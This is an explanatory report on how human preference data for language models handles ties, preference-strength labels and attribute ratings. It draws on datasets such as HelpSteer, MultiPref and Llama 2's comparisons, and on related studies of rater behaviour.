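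Evidence on training with human ties is limited. Liu and colleagues found that a tie-aware model beat Bradley–Terry, but they used ties labelled by language models because few human datasets included any. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that tie-aware training methods could use labelled ties in translation and summarisation without the loss of performance that tied pairs otherwise caused.

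The treatment of ties also affects comparisons between whole models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* measures the margin by which the winning share of votes exceeds 50%. Among the closest tenth of well-sampled Arena comparisons, the margin was at most 13.3 percentage points when ties were dropped and at most 10.5 when each tie counted as half a vote for each model. By the paper's estimate, the smaller margin takes about 60% more judgments to detect. This overstates how many extra judgments keeping ties requires, because an evaluator who drops ties still has to collect them. If a fifth of votes are ties, collecting 186 decisive votes takes about 230 judgments.

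### What a tie can mean

A rater may declare a tie on the necklace pair because both answers seem good enough or both seem bad. Or the rater may see no difference that matters, think that the long answer's completeness and the short answer's brevity cancel out, or be unable to decide.

How a developer should respond to a tie depends on what the rater meant by it. The developer could use both answers as training examples if they are good, but should use neither if they are bad. If the answers have different advantages that cancel out, a better answer might combine them. If the rater cannot decide, a clearer prompt or an expert may help.

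Liu and colleagues give examples from Anthropic's data in which ten reward models, on average, found almost no gap between the responses. In one, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. In another, the user asks about the meaning and themes of *Oliver Twist*. One response lists themes, such as the temptations of London, while the other gives a rambling account of poverty and homelessness. A tie on the running pair would probably mean that the difference doesn't matter. On the *Oliver Twist* pair, where the responses differ plainly, it would more likely mean that their faults and merits balance. (The near-zero gaps come from reward models, so people might not have declared ties on either pair.)

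Some projects only partly separate these meanings. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) had human raters check its results and reserved "Tie" for equally good responses. A separate answer, "Both bad / cannot judge", covered wrong or malformed responses as well as items that raters could not judge reliably, so a rater who was certain that both responses were wrong gave the same answer as one who could not tell.

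Information can also be lost when votes are coded. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a release of about 128,000 votes, codes a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5, but codes both a loss and a "both bad" vote as 0. An analyst who reads every 0 as a win for the other model would credit that model with wins in comparisons where users had rejected both responses.

In *SIPO* (2025), a study of image and video generation, raters chose "tie" if they found two results essentially indistinguishable. Each group of four raters produced one combined label, which was also "tie" if the group's vote was tied. A group split two against two, with firm preferences on both sides, would therefore get the same label as a group that saw no difference, so anyone studying disagreement needs the individual votes.

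*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that ties are not noise, and that several ties on one pair show shared indifference, not disagreement. This is a fair reading if raters chose the tie option only when they were indifferent. But undecided raters might also choose it, and they might disagree sharply once they decided.

Economists separate indifference from indecision with a small-improvement test. They take two options between which a person has no clear preference, improve one slightly, and ask again. An indifferent person then has a reason to take the improved option, but an undecided person often remains undecided because the improvement is trivial compared with the reasons for each option. In Flanigan and Si's example, someone with no preference between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag would save the sandwich if it came with a five-dollar note, but someone torn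 between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers would probably still be torn if there were 1,001 strangers.

A developer could try this on the necklace pair by fixing a clumsy sentence in the long answer, then separately making a similar improvement to the short one. Raters must be able to notice each improvement, which the developer can check by asking them to compare each new version with its original.

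Each response should be improved in turn, because improving only one can make a near tie look like indecision. Suppose a rater notices only gaps of at least 1, and the short answer is 0.6 ahead. Improving the long answer by 1.2 puts the long answer 0.6 ahead, so the rater still sees a tie. Improving the short answer by 1.2 instead puts it 1.8 ahead, which breaks the tie. If the rater still reports a tie after either improvement, the rater is probably undecided.

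The test requires new responses and repeated judgments, so it suits a small sample better than a whole dataset. Offering "no preference" and "cannot decide" as separate answers takes less work, but it relies on raters knowing which applies to them.

### How often people declare ties

Tie rates can vary widely with the question asked. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) introduced HUMAINE, an evaluation with 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two anonymous AI models at once. After at least three exchanges, participants compared the models on four qualities and picked an overall winner, with a tie option each time. They declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% on the overall winner.

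The same people answered both questions about the same conversations, so differences between raters or models can't explain this gap. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be about equally safe, or that ordinary conversations give people little chance to judge safety. Most participants were looking for information, so many probably saw nothing relevant to ethics. The form had no "cannot judge" answer, which made a tie the natural substitute. The 65% is therefore weak evidence that people consider the models equally trustworthy.

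A forced choice on that question would have been worse. If most participants have seen nothing relevant, many would have to guess or name the model they liked better overall, so the resulting "safety" preferences would partly measure something other than safety.

Participants aged 55 and over declared ties 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for those aged 18 to 34, which Petrova and colleagues describe as a 29% rise in indecisiveness. Ties on how well the models performed the task rose from 32% to 39%, but ties on communication style stayed between 17% and 20% in every age group, so the increase does not simply reflect a general habit of pressing "tie".

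"Indecisiveness" is only one explanation, however. Older participants may have been indifferent more often, or may have chosen topics on which the models gave similar answers. They may also have seen different pairs of models, because HUMAINE chose pairings separately for each demographic group and favoured those whose outcome was hard to predict. This probably raised tie rates in every group, perhaps more in some than in others.

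Even a clear tie option will not capture all indifference, because a rater who makes up a preference on the spot has no particular reason to press "tie". Ghafouri and colleagues cite sixty years of behavioural research on such non-attitudes.

A project can estimate the size of this problem with a control used in taste tests, in which people compare two identical samples. If raters name a winner in 40% of judgments between texts that don't really differ, the tie option misses about 40% of indifference on those pairs. This measured rate could replace the assumed one in the earlier 100-pair example. However, raters would easily recognise two copies of the same text, so the developer would have to use light rewordings, and some raters might really prefer one wording.

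### Letting raters accept several answers

A different approach is to let raters choose more than one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choices with response sets, in which raters select every answer they consider reasonable. A rater asked whether a text is toxic could select "yes", "no" or both.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose the short necklace answer and 40 choose the long one. This could happen because 60 consider only the short answer reasonable and 40 only the long one. It could also happen because 20 consider only the short answer reasonable, while the other 80 would accept either and split evenly when forced to choose. A developer who always gave the short answer would be giving 40 raters an answer they consider unreasonable in the first case, but none in the second.

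Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot recover the response sets in such cases, even if raters never make mistakes. Recovery requires a separate answer for each set that a rater might select. For the toxicity question, adding "maybe" is enough if raters are told to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. A tie option can do the same when raters compare two responses, provided the guidelines reserve it for cases in which either choice would be reasonable. If raters also choose it when both responses are bad or when they cannot decide, the response sets again cannot be recovered.

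Clearer options can also save money by reducing the number of ratings needed. Guerdan and colleagues simulated the task of choosing an AI judge that best matches human ratings. When raters had a separate answer for every response set, one rating per item worked as well as three ratings per item when they didn't. Forced choices often harmed the selection more than simulated rater errors did.

The study also reanalysed a real toxicity dataset in which "not toxic" and "hard to say" were merged. Since nobody had collected response sets, the reanalysis had to assume what share of raters in the merged group would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer. At 30%, the judge selected by agreement with majority votes matched human decisions about which comments to suppress only 55% of the time, against 84% for the best judge available. At 0% to 20%, the same judge was the best choice. The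 correct share is unknown, but the results show that the best choice of judge can depend on information lost when "hard to say" is merged with another answer.

Raters can also judge each response separately as acceptable or unacceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tried this with 20 people in Malaysia. The prompts were about local questions where people's backgrounds might affect which answers they accept. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For each of the 107 prompts, three participants judged all three responses.

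For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. Keeping only the most widely accepted response would discard the others, which Chua and colleagues call "hidden consensus".

Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If each participant had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 86 prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted responses, almost exactly the number observed. The count therefore mostly reflects how readily participants accepted responses, and doesn't show that they agreed about which ones were acceptable. Their written reasons do suggest that they had sensible grounds for accepting at least some of the discarded responses.

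Choosing a single winner also distorted the results. The response in position A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, even though B received more acceptances than A (220 against 212). With three participants per prompt, many responses must have tied for first place, and breaking ties in favour of the earlier position would produce this pattern. Counting every response with majority support gives much more even totals of 79 prompts for A, 80 for B and 73 for C.

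The study shows that raters will readily accept more than one response when the format lets them, so a response that loses a forced choice may still be acceptable to the person who rejected it. But the study had only twenty participants, a "majority" may be only two of them, and the prompts were deliberately value-laden, so it cannot show how often Malaysians, or users in general, would accept several responses.

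However, a rater may accept both necklace answers and still strongly prefer the short one. Asking first whether each answer is acceptable and then which is better, with a tie option, would record acceptability and preference separately. It would also distinguish ties between good responses from ties between bad ones. It would not distinguish a rater who saw no important difference from one who thought one answer's completeness offset the other's brevity, because both raters would accept the two answers and declare a tie.

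## Reading preference strength scales

A developer can force raters to choose and still ask how strong their preference is. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta did this for its chat models. A rater wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model and had to choose one. The rater then said whether the chosen response was "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, some judged for helpfulness and others for safety.

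The last label covers both small differences and doubt. On the necklace pair, a rater who thinks the answers are almost equally good would use it, and so would a rater who can't decide whether completeness or brevity matters more.

Meta used a different form to compare its finished models with those of other developers. The form had seven answers, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with "About the same" in the middle. Indifferent raters could choose "About the same", but there was no separate answer for raters who were unsure.

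### Strength and predictability

Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and tested both on pairs of responses held out from training. A reward model is right about a pair if it gives the higher score to the response the rater chose, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Rater's label | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
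|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

On pairs with the weakest label, both models did little better than chance. Touvron and colleagues attribute the decline to raters judging similar responses subjectively and relying on fine details. They add that people agree with each other more often when responses are more distinct.

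These models were trained on the strength labels as well as the choices, through a margin in the training objective, and this might have produced the pattern. But a helpfulness model trained without the margin shows nearly the same decline, from 79.1% to 54.5%. The rater's choice is therefore hard to predict on weakly labelled pairs, even for a model trained without the strength labels.

Weak labels were also common. If the overall figures count every test pair equally, raters labeled at most 33% of the helpfulness pairs and 24% of the safety pairs "significantly better", because a larger share would have raised those figures.

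Over the 14 batches, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to steadily better models, which left raters choosing between two equally good answers. That is plausible, but other changes may also have contributed. The weekly volume grew from about 5,600 comparisons to about 249,000 as Meta brought in more raters, and new raters may have used the strongest label more cautiously. Meta also asked raters to move from simple to more complex prompts, and the average example nearly doubled in length, which may have made responses harder to compare. Because the weakest label covers both small differences and doubt, it is unclear from the trend whether raters more often found the responses equal or were more often unsure.

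It is harder to tell from these results whether raters strongly prefer opposite responses. The helpfulness model's ranking differed from the rater's on 19.3% of the "significantly better" pairs. Some of these differences are presumably model errors. But suppose 80% of raters would call the short necklace answer significantly better and 20% would say the same of the long one. A model that gives each response a single score could then match at most 80% of their labels. Sampling error aside, 19.3% is therefore an upper limit on the share of the strongest helpfulness labels that favour the response most raters with strong preferences rejected.

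The corresponding limit for safety is only 5.7%, but Meta's rules may explain part of the difference. Touvron and colleagues left out every example in which the rater chose an unsafe response over a safe one, because they believed people would also prefer safer responses. The data therefore exclude any strong preference for the unsafe response in such pairs. The safety model was also right on 94.3% of pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, exactly its accuracy on "significantly better" pairs. This may be a coincidence, but the two groups of pairs may also largely overlap. If they do, raters often used the strongest safety label for a difference that Meta's guidelines had already defined.

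Strong labels do clash in other data, including MultiPref.

### From a felt difference to a label

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, treat a strength label as a range of score differences. Write s = r_A − r_B for the difference between the scores of responses A and B. Each time a rater judges the pair, the rater feels this difference plus some random noise, and the label depends on the range into which the felt difference falls. Thresholds separate the ranges. With thresholds t_1 < t_2 < t_3 on A's side,

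P(A slightly better) = σ(t_2 − s) − σ(t_1 − s)

P(A better) = σ(t_3 − s) − σ(t_2 − s)

P(A much better) = 1 − σ(t_3 − s)

In the symmetric version of the model, the thresholds on B's side are −t_1, −t_2 and −t_3. A felt difference between −t_1 and t_1 produces a tie. If the scale has no tie option, t_1 is 0. If it has a tie option but no grades of strength, only t_1 remains, and the formulas reduce to Rao and Kupper's tie model with t_1 = ln θ.

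Suppose two raters, Anna and Ben, use a scale without a tie, and both feel that the short necklace answer is ahead by 1.5 on average. Anna says "better" once the difference reaches 0.5 and "much better" once it reaches 1. Ben waits until 2 and 4. Without noise, Anna would answer "much better" and Ben "slightly better", although they feel exactly the same difference. With noise, they would give each label this often:

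| Label | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer much better | 62% | 8% |
| Short answer better | 11% | 30% |
| Short answer slightly better | 9% | 44% |
| Long answer slightly better | 6% | 15% |
| Long answer better | 4% | 3% |
| Long answer much better | 8% | 0% |

Anna and Ben each choose the short answer 82% of the time, so they name the same winner 70% of the time. But they give the same label only 13% of the time. Two raters with Anna's thresholds would give the same label 42% of the time, and two with Ben's would do so 31% of the time. An analyst who looked only at how often Anna's and Ben's labels matched exactly might conclude that they had very different tastes.

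Anna's low thresholds also mean that noise alone leads her to call the long answer much better 8% of the time. Two raters with her thresholds would give opposite "much better" labels about 9% of the time without any conflict between them. Opposite strong labels are therefore better evidence of conflict when they come from raters who seldom use the strongest label.

Afsharrad and colleagues estimate the thresholds and scores together from data. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2's preference data, their model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and was within one step 72.5% of the time. Based on the mix of labels in the whole dataset, always answering 0 would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one step about 55% of the time. The model evidently learned something about strength from the text, but its exact predictions are only modestly better than this rule. On HelpSteer3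 validation data, it was exactly right about 55% of the time and within one step about 85% of the time.

HelpSteer's raters had no option to say that two responses were about equal or that they were unsure. After NVIDIA's filtering and rounding, a 0 can only mean that two raters slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other. The middle range of Afsharrad and colleagues' model therefore contains 2–1 splits, and its thresholds describe the combined label of three people, although they interpret 0 as the answer of a single rater who finds the responses about equal or is unsure.

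The model also uses one set of thresholds for all raters, so it cannot represent the difference between Anna and Ben. Afsharrad and colleagues did test the effect of moving labels one step up or down, which they present as a model of raters who consistently overstate or understate their preferences. Even when they moved every label, average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% with the original labels.

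However, they chose the direction of each move at random. Random moves in both directions tend to cancel out over many pairs, whereas a rater who always overstates errs in the same direction each time. A one-step move also can't turn a preference for one response into a preference for the other, because 0 lies between them. The test shows that the method tolerates imprecise labels, but not that it handles raters with different habits.

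### Training and habit

Guidelines can bring raters' thresholds closer together. In HelpSteer3, raters scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the guidelines tied the strength of a preference to the gap between the two scores. "Slightly better" meant a gap of at most 1, "better" a gap of 1 or 2, and "much better" a gap of at least 2. These ranges overlap, so one rater can call a gap of 2 "better" and another can call it "much better" under the same rules. The guidelines also described typical cases, such as answering "much better" when one response is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake.

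The HelpSteer3 guidelines put matters of personal preference under "slightly better", so strength measures how serious a response's faults are more than how much the rater cares. If one rater strongly prefers a short answer to the necklace question and another just as strongly prefers a long one, but both see the difference as a matter of taste, both should answer "slightly better", and their conflict will look like a near tie.

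Groups of raters can use a scale differently even with shared guidelines. Wang and colleagues report that combined labels in HelpSteer3's general, STEM and code subsets peak near −2 and +2, while those in the multilingual subset peak near 0. Scale AI managed the raters for the first three subsets, and another company, Translated, managed those for the multilingual subset. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments, while Translated's raters more often hedged.

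Averaging probably makes the peaks at −2 and +2 sharper than they were in the individual votes. If three raters agree on the winner and each picks one of the three strengths at random, their rounded average is "better" in 19 of 27 cases. But Wang and colleagues describe the same processing for all four subsets, so averaging alone can't explain why the multilingual subset differs.

Wang and colleagues also offer a rival explanation, that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. These prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users volunteered before April 2023. Models were weaker then, especially in languages other than English, so users may have kept their requests simple. Different models may give similar answers to simple requests, which would leave raters with smaller differences to report.

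The other datasets only partly support this explanation. HelpSteer2-Preference also took its prompts from ShareGPT, and its labels also peak near 0. But the code subset of HelpSteer3 drew on ShareGPT too, and its labels peak near −2 and +2. Code may be a special case, since a program that doesn't run is worse than one that does. A developer could test the two explanations by giving both companies' raters the same few hundred pairs in a language that both groups read well. If Scale AI's raters still gave stronger labels, easier prompts could not be the reason.

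### Comparing one rater's "much better" with another's

Having two raters label the same pairs would show whether they use the labels differently, but not whether one of them cares more. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) notes a related limit of forced choices, which is that the probability of each choice stays the same if the score difference and the noise both double.

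The argument extends to strength labels if the thresholds double as well. Imagine a third rater who feels every difference twice as strongly as Anna, wavers twice as much and sets her thresholds twice as high. She would give each label exactly as often as Anna does, however many pairs they judged. The labels therefore can't show that one of them has stronger preferences unless something else fixes the unit.

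Khorasani and colleagues also checked whether strength labels in HelpSteer3 predict which response another rater will prefer. Their results support the relevance of the labels, but such a check can't show that the steps between labels are equal or distinguish a larger difference from less noise. NVIDIA's filters alone could also make stronger labels better predictors of another rater's preference. The three retained votes differ by at most 2 points and nobody can vote 0, so a slight preference can appear beside a vote for the other response, but a "better" or "much better" vote can't.

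Some researchers try to estimate each rater's scoring habits and correct for them. *PEBS* (2026) deals with scores from 0 to 100, where raters differ in their baseline and in how widely they spread their scores. A reward model trained on the pooled scores learns the habits of an average rater who may not resemble any real one. *PEBS* estimates the baseline and spread for each rater, and pulls these estimates towards the group's so that a few unusual scores don't lead to an extreme correction.

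*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) combines clinicians' judgments about mental healthcare tasks in a similar way. The model includes an offset and a slope for each clinician when estimating the quality of the answers, but these terms are not used in the final preference probabilities.

Such corrections treat a rater's use of the scale as a habit to remove. A rater may give extreme scores because they like big numbers or because the differences matter a great deal to them. The correction is the same in both cases, so it can remove real differences in how much people care.

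*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest only within groups, such as all those made by one rater. The pairs that Anna labelled "much better" rank above those she labelled "better", and the same goes for Ben's pairs, but the method never ranks Anna's pairs against Ben's. It assumes only that a stronger label from the same rater tends to mean a larger difference.

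For a group of two comparisons, write s_1 for the score gap between winner and loser in the stronger preference and s_2 for the gap in the weaker one. The probability of the observed ranking is

P = [e^(s_1) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + 1)] × [e^(s_2) / (e^(s_2) + 1)].

Training adjusts the scores to maximise this probability. This favours a larger gap for the stronger preference and positive gaps for both, so that each winner scores above its loser. The 1 in each denominator stands for an artificial last-placed item with a gap of 0. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

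Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on simulated choices, using response time as a measure of preference strength because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. The simulation gave each group its own response speed. ResponseRank needed only 61–83% of the data to match the accuracy that Bradley–Terry reached with the full dataset. A version that ranked all the comparisons together was only slightly better than Bradley–Terry. This supports ranking within groups, but the simulation included the kind of difference between groups that the method is designed to handle.

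The results on real preferences were weaker. Ranking MultiPref's pairs by each rater's own labels, slight or significant, improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people report strength imprecisely, and that the method can rank two comparisons only if their labels differ. Raters used the two labels unevenly, which limited the number of useful rankings. A scale with more grades might give better results, but this experiment can't show that.

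Response times did poorly on MultiPref, perhaps because raters also had to rate separate qualities and write justifications, which took time however strong their preference was. Random rankings also improved accuracy on MultiPref's own test pairs, so some of the improvement there came from the training method rather than from information about strength. Random rankings did not improve accuracy on RewardBench 2.

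The largest gain on RewardBench 2, 3.0 percentage points, came from ranking pairs by how closely the four raters agreed, without grouping by rater. With this signal, the method matched Bradley–Terry's final result using about 30% fewer pairs. However, raters can disagree even when each has a strong preference, so a reward model that learns strength from agreement would treat a 2–2 split between firm preferences as a weak preference.

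## Using attribute ratings to locate a disagreement

Suppose two raters call the 53-word necklace answer much better and two others strongly prefer the 356-word one. Their labels show a sharp disagreement but not its source. The raters may have noticed different things in the text, or they may have noticed the same things and wanted different answers. Asking them to rate each quality separately can help distinguish these cases, provided the questions cover the qualities that divide them.

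### What HelpSteer and MultiPref ask

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, describe NVIDIA's first dataset of this kind. About 200 raters scored 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- Helpfulness is how useful the response is overall, from missing what the user wanted to matching it completely.
- Correctness covers both facts and completeness, so a response loses points for leaving out something the prompt required.
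- Coherence is whether the response is clear and consistent and avoids repeating itself.
- Complexity runs from language a child could follow to the language of an expert.
- Verbosity runs from the shortest possible answer to a lengthy one, given what the prompt calls for.

Only one rater scored each response in this first dataset, so it can't show disagreement between raters. HelpSteer2 kept the five scores and required at least three raters per response. It also added checkboxes for specific faults, such as incorrect information or missing key information, and a pass-or-fail question on safety. The checkboxes can show when two raters gave the same score for different reasons, such as when both give a 2 for correctness but one found a false claim and the other found missing information.

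Helpfulness, correctness and coherence are rated from bad to good. Complexity and verbosity ratings only describe the response, so a 4 on either is no better than a 0. In an example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a user asks whether a paragraph contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 0 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness. A full-sentence answer gets 2 for verbosity and 3 for helpfulness, with the same score for correctness. A rater who likes full sentences could agree with both verbosity scores but reverse the helpfulness scores.

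Helpfulness is closer to an overall judgment than to a separate attribute, and the HelpSteer2 guidelines call it an "overall quality rating". In the first HelpSteer, the other four attributes together explain 73% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness correlates most strongly with helpfulness, at 0.85 in HelpSteer and 0.94 in HelpSteer2. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that length influenced HelpSteer2's raters less. But the correlation could also be near zero if some raters preferred long answers and others short ones, or if most raters disliked both extremes.

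MultiPref's raters compared the two responses on each attribute instead of scoring each response separately. Kaufmann and colleagues report that two of the four raters on each pair had a graduate degree in the relevant field and the other two were ordinary crowdworkers. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), each rater independently judged helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference. Zhang and colleagues found that length played a part in many of the dataset's disagreements, but none of the three attributes describes length.

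### Scores and weights

*JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, splits a verdict into two steps. "Perception" is how the judge compares the responses on each attribute, and "prioritization" is how much each difference counts towards the overall preference. The simplest way to combine the two steps is a weighted sum:

overall preference = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + …

Each x is the difference the rater sees between the two responses on one attribute, and each w is the weight the rater gives that attribute. The weights add up to 1. The rater prefers the first response if the total is positive and the second if it is negative. A total of zero is a tie.

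Take the long necklace answer as the first response, and suppose that only correctness (including completeness) and concision matter. Four raters might judge the pair like this:

| Rater | Correctness difference | Concision difference | Weights | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | +2 | −2 | 0.7 and 0.3 | +0.8, long answer |
| Dev | +2 | −2 | 0.3 and 0.7 | −0.8, short answer |
| Elena | −1 | 0 | 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.7, short answer |
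| Finn | +2 | −2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0, tie |

Carla and Dev see the same differences but disagree because they weight them differently. Elena uses the same weights as Carla, so their disagreement comes from what each of them sees. Finn's tie comes from two large advantages that cancel out.

Dev and Elena would look alike on a strength scale, since both prefer the short answer by about the same amount. Their attribute scores show that Dev thinks the long answer is more complete but too long, whereas Elena thinks it gets something wrong. If Elena is mistaken, a fact check could change her verdict but would not change Dev's. Attribute scores also distinguish Finn from a rater who sees no difference on either quality, although both would press "tie".

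Rating concision implies that being concise is good. A project that instead records verbosity as a neutral description has to allow negative weights, because some raters dislike extra length and others prefer it.

The weighted sum also assumes that a large enough advantage on one attribute can make up for any disadvantage on another. This doesn't fit a rater who rejects every unsafe response, however helpful it is. It also doesn't fit the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, in which Wang and colleagues told raters to settle trade-offs by prioritizing instruction following, correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. Under those rules, Dev should choose the long answer. If he chose the short one, an analyst would have good reason to record an error, though his choice would also show how he would weight the two qualities without those rules.

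### Whose scores match the verdict

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests how far MultiPref's attribute answers account for its overall preferences. It uses a rule that needs no weights, in which a response wins only if it is better than the other on at least one attribute and worse on none. If each response is better on some attribute, or the two are equal on all three, the rule picks no winner.

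Pan and colleagues applied the rule to later judgments by 80 raters who had each judged at least 50 earlier pairs. They ran it once with the rater's own attribute answers and once with the average of the other three raters' answers, and compared each result with the rater's own overall preference. The main comparison covers 2,707 judgments in which the rater preferred one response overall and the rule produced a winner both times. They also checked 2,175 judgments using one other rater's answers instead of the average.

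| Attribute answers used | Verdicts contradicted, main comparison | Verdicts contradicted, single-rater check |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's own | 16 of 2,707 (0.6%) | 12 of 2,175 (0.6%) |
| Average of the other three raters | 780 of 2,707 (28.8%) | 590 of 2,175 (27.1%) |
| One other rater | Not used | 651 of 2,175 (29.9%) |

Other people's attribute answers contradict fewer of a rater's verdicts than random picks would, which is about half, but they are still a poor substitute for the rater's own answers. Averaging doesn't explain the gap, because a single other person's answers do about as badly. A few eccentric raters don't explain it either. When Pan and colleagues counted errors separately for each of the 80 raters, the rater's own answers did better for 73 and equally well for seven.

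Much of the disagreement in MultiPref is therefore present in the attribute answers. Raters who reach opposite verdicts on these pairs are mostly like Carla and Elena, who see different things, so an analyst can explain their verdicts without assuming that they weight the attributes differently.

This doesn't show that raters share the same weights, because the 2,707 judgments contain no trade-offs. When every attribute that differs favours the same response, any positive weights produce the same winner. Pairs with trade-offs seem to be uncommon in this data. In 3,269 (93%) of the 3,515 judgments with an overall winner, the rater's own attribute answers were enough to determine a winner. Weights could therefore have decided at most 7% of the verdicts, and some of those came from raters who marked all three attributes equal.

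MultiPref's choice of attributes may explain why trade-offs are so uncommon. "Helpfulness" is broad enough to contain most of what raters care about, including length. Dev might mark the short answer as more helpful because it is quick to read, and Carla might mark the long one as more helpful because it covers more. The analysis would then count their difference in taste as a difference in helpfulness scores.

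Better evidence about weights comes from pairs on which raters report the same trade-off. Pan and colleagues looked at 700 MultiPref pairs, chosen to include many trade-offs, and found 73 on which all four raters agreed, for every attribute, which response was better or that the two were equal. Of these, 23 had a trade-off, with some attributes favouring one response and some the other. Raters preferred opposite responses overall in seven of the 23. In four of those seven, raters on opposite sides had given identical answers on all three attributes, including how large each difference was. None of the other 50 pairs, which had no trade-off, produced opposite overall preferences.

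Different weights would create this pattern. An unlisted quality such as length, or a careless answer, could also have affected some of the seven verdicts. The 23 pairs are too few to estimate how common such conflict is, but they do show that raters can agree on every attribute in the form and still prefer different responses. The 73 pairs also show how seldom all four raters agree on the attributes, although the proportion would differ in a random sample.

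Replacing a rater's attribute answers with the other raters' average can also hide indifference. The average produced a winner in 1,071 judgments where the rater's own answers did not, and in 938 of those the rater had declared an overall tie. Analysts who study ties therefore need to keep each rater's attribute answers together with that rater's overall verdict.

Language models can't easily fill in the missing attribute answers. Pan and colleagues had two models, GPT-6.1-sol and Qwen3.8-27B, compare responses on MultiPref's three attributes. The same rule, applied to either model's answers, contradicted the human rater's verdict about 37% of the time. These samples had a different mix of pairs, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 30% for another human rater, but it gives no reason to think a model would do better.

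### Scores that follow the verdict

Raters may also choose a winner first and then rate the attributes to match. Psychologists call this the halo effect, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces to work by Thorndike in 1920. Someone who likes a response overall may rate it as more truthful and less harmful without checking either.

A strong halo effect would produce nearly the same results as MultiPref's. Each rater's attribute answers would almost never contradict that rater's own verdict, but they would contradict another rater's verdict about as often as the two raters preferred opposite responses. The 0.6% and 29.9% therefore can't show whether the attribute answers caused the verdicts or followed from them.

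The same question applies to the 0.94 correlation between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness matters more once nearly all responses are coherent. A halo effect could also raise the correlation, and so could the guidelines, which define both scores partly by how well the response follows the prompt. Verbosity ratings are probably less prone to a halo effect, because neither end of the verbosity scale is better and a favourable impression therefore has no clear direction in which to shift them.

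Asking for attribute scores before the overall verdict, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, may slightly reduce the verdict's influence on those scores, but raters can still form an overall impression while reading. A project could instead have one group score the attributes and another give only overall preferences. This prevents a recorded verdict from influencing the attribute scores, but the project can then no longer compare a person's verdict with that person's own scores, which is necessary to locate a disagreement.

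A small experiment can measure the effect directly. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* tests language models by asking them to evaluate one attribute of something, with and without a favourable or unfavourable description of an unrelated attribute. A developer could do the same with human raters by making the opening of the long necklace answer ruder without changing its facts. If the answer's correctness scores fall, raters are letting their general impression of it affect those scores.

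### Estimating a rater's weights

When a rater's attribute answers conflict, the verdict limits the possible weights the rater puts on each attribute. Suppose a rater sees differences of +2 on correctness and −2 on concision and picks the first response. If the two weights sum to 1, the weight on correctness must be above 0.5. On another pair the differences are +1 and −2, and the rater picks the second response, so the weight must be below 0.67. Every weight between 0.5 and 0.67 predicts a win for the first response on a new pair with differences of +2 and −1. If the differences are +2 and −3, the two verdicts can't predict the winner, because the result changes at a weight of 0.6.

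Pan and colleagues tried this on the same 80 MultiPref raters, using up to four earlier trade-off pairs for each. Thirteen raters had no such pairs. For two others, no set of weights fit all the verdicts, so either their weights had changed from pair to pair or the weighted sum was the wrong model for them. With the inferred weights, the rule could decide 110 judgments that it had previously left open. Raters had named an overall winner in 106 of these, and the rule predicted the wrong winner in 16 (15%), compared with 0.7% for pairs without a trade-off.

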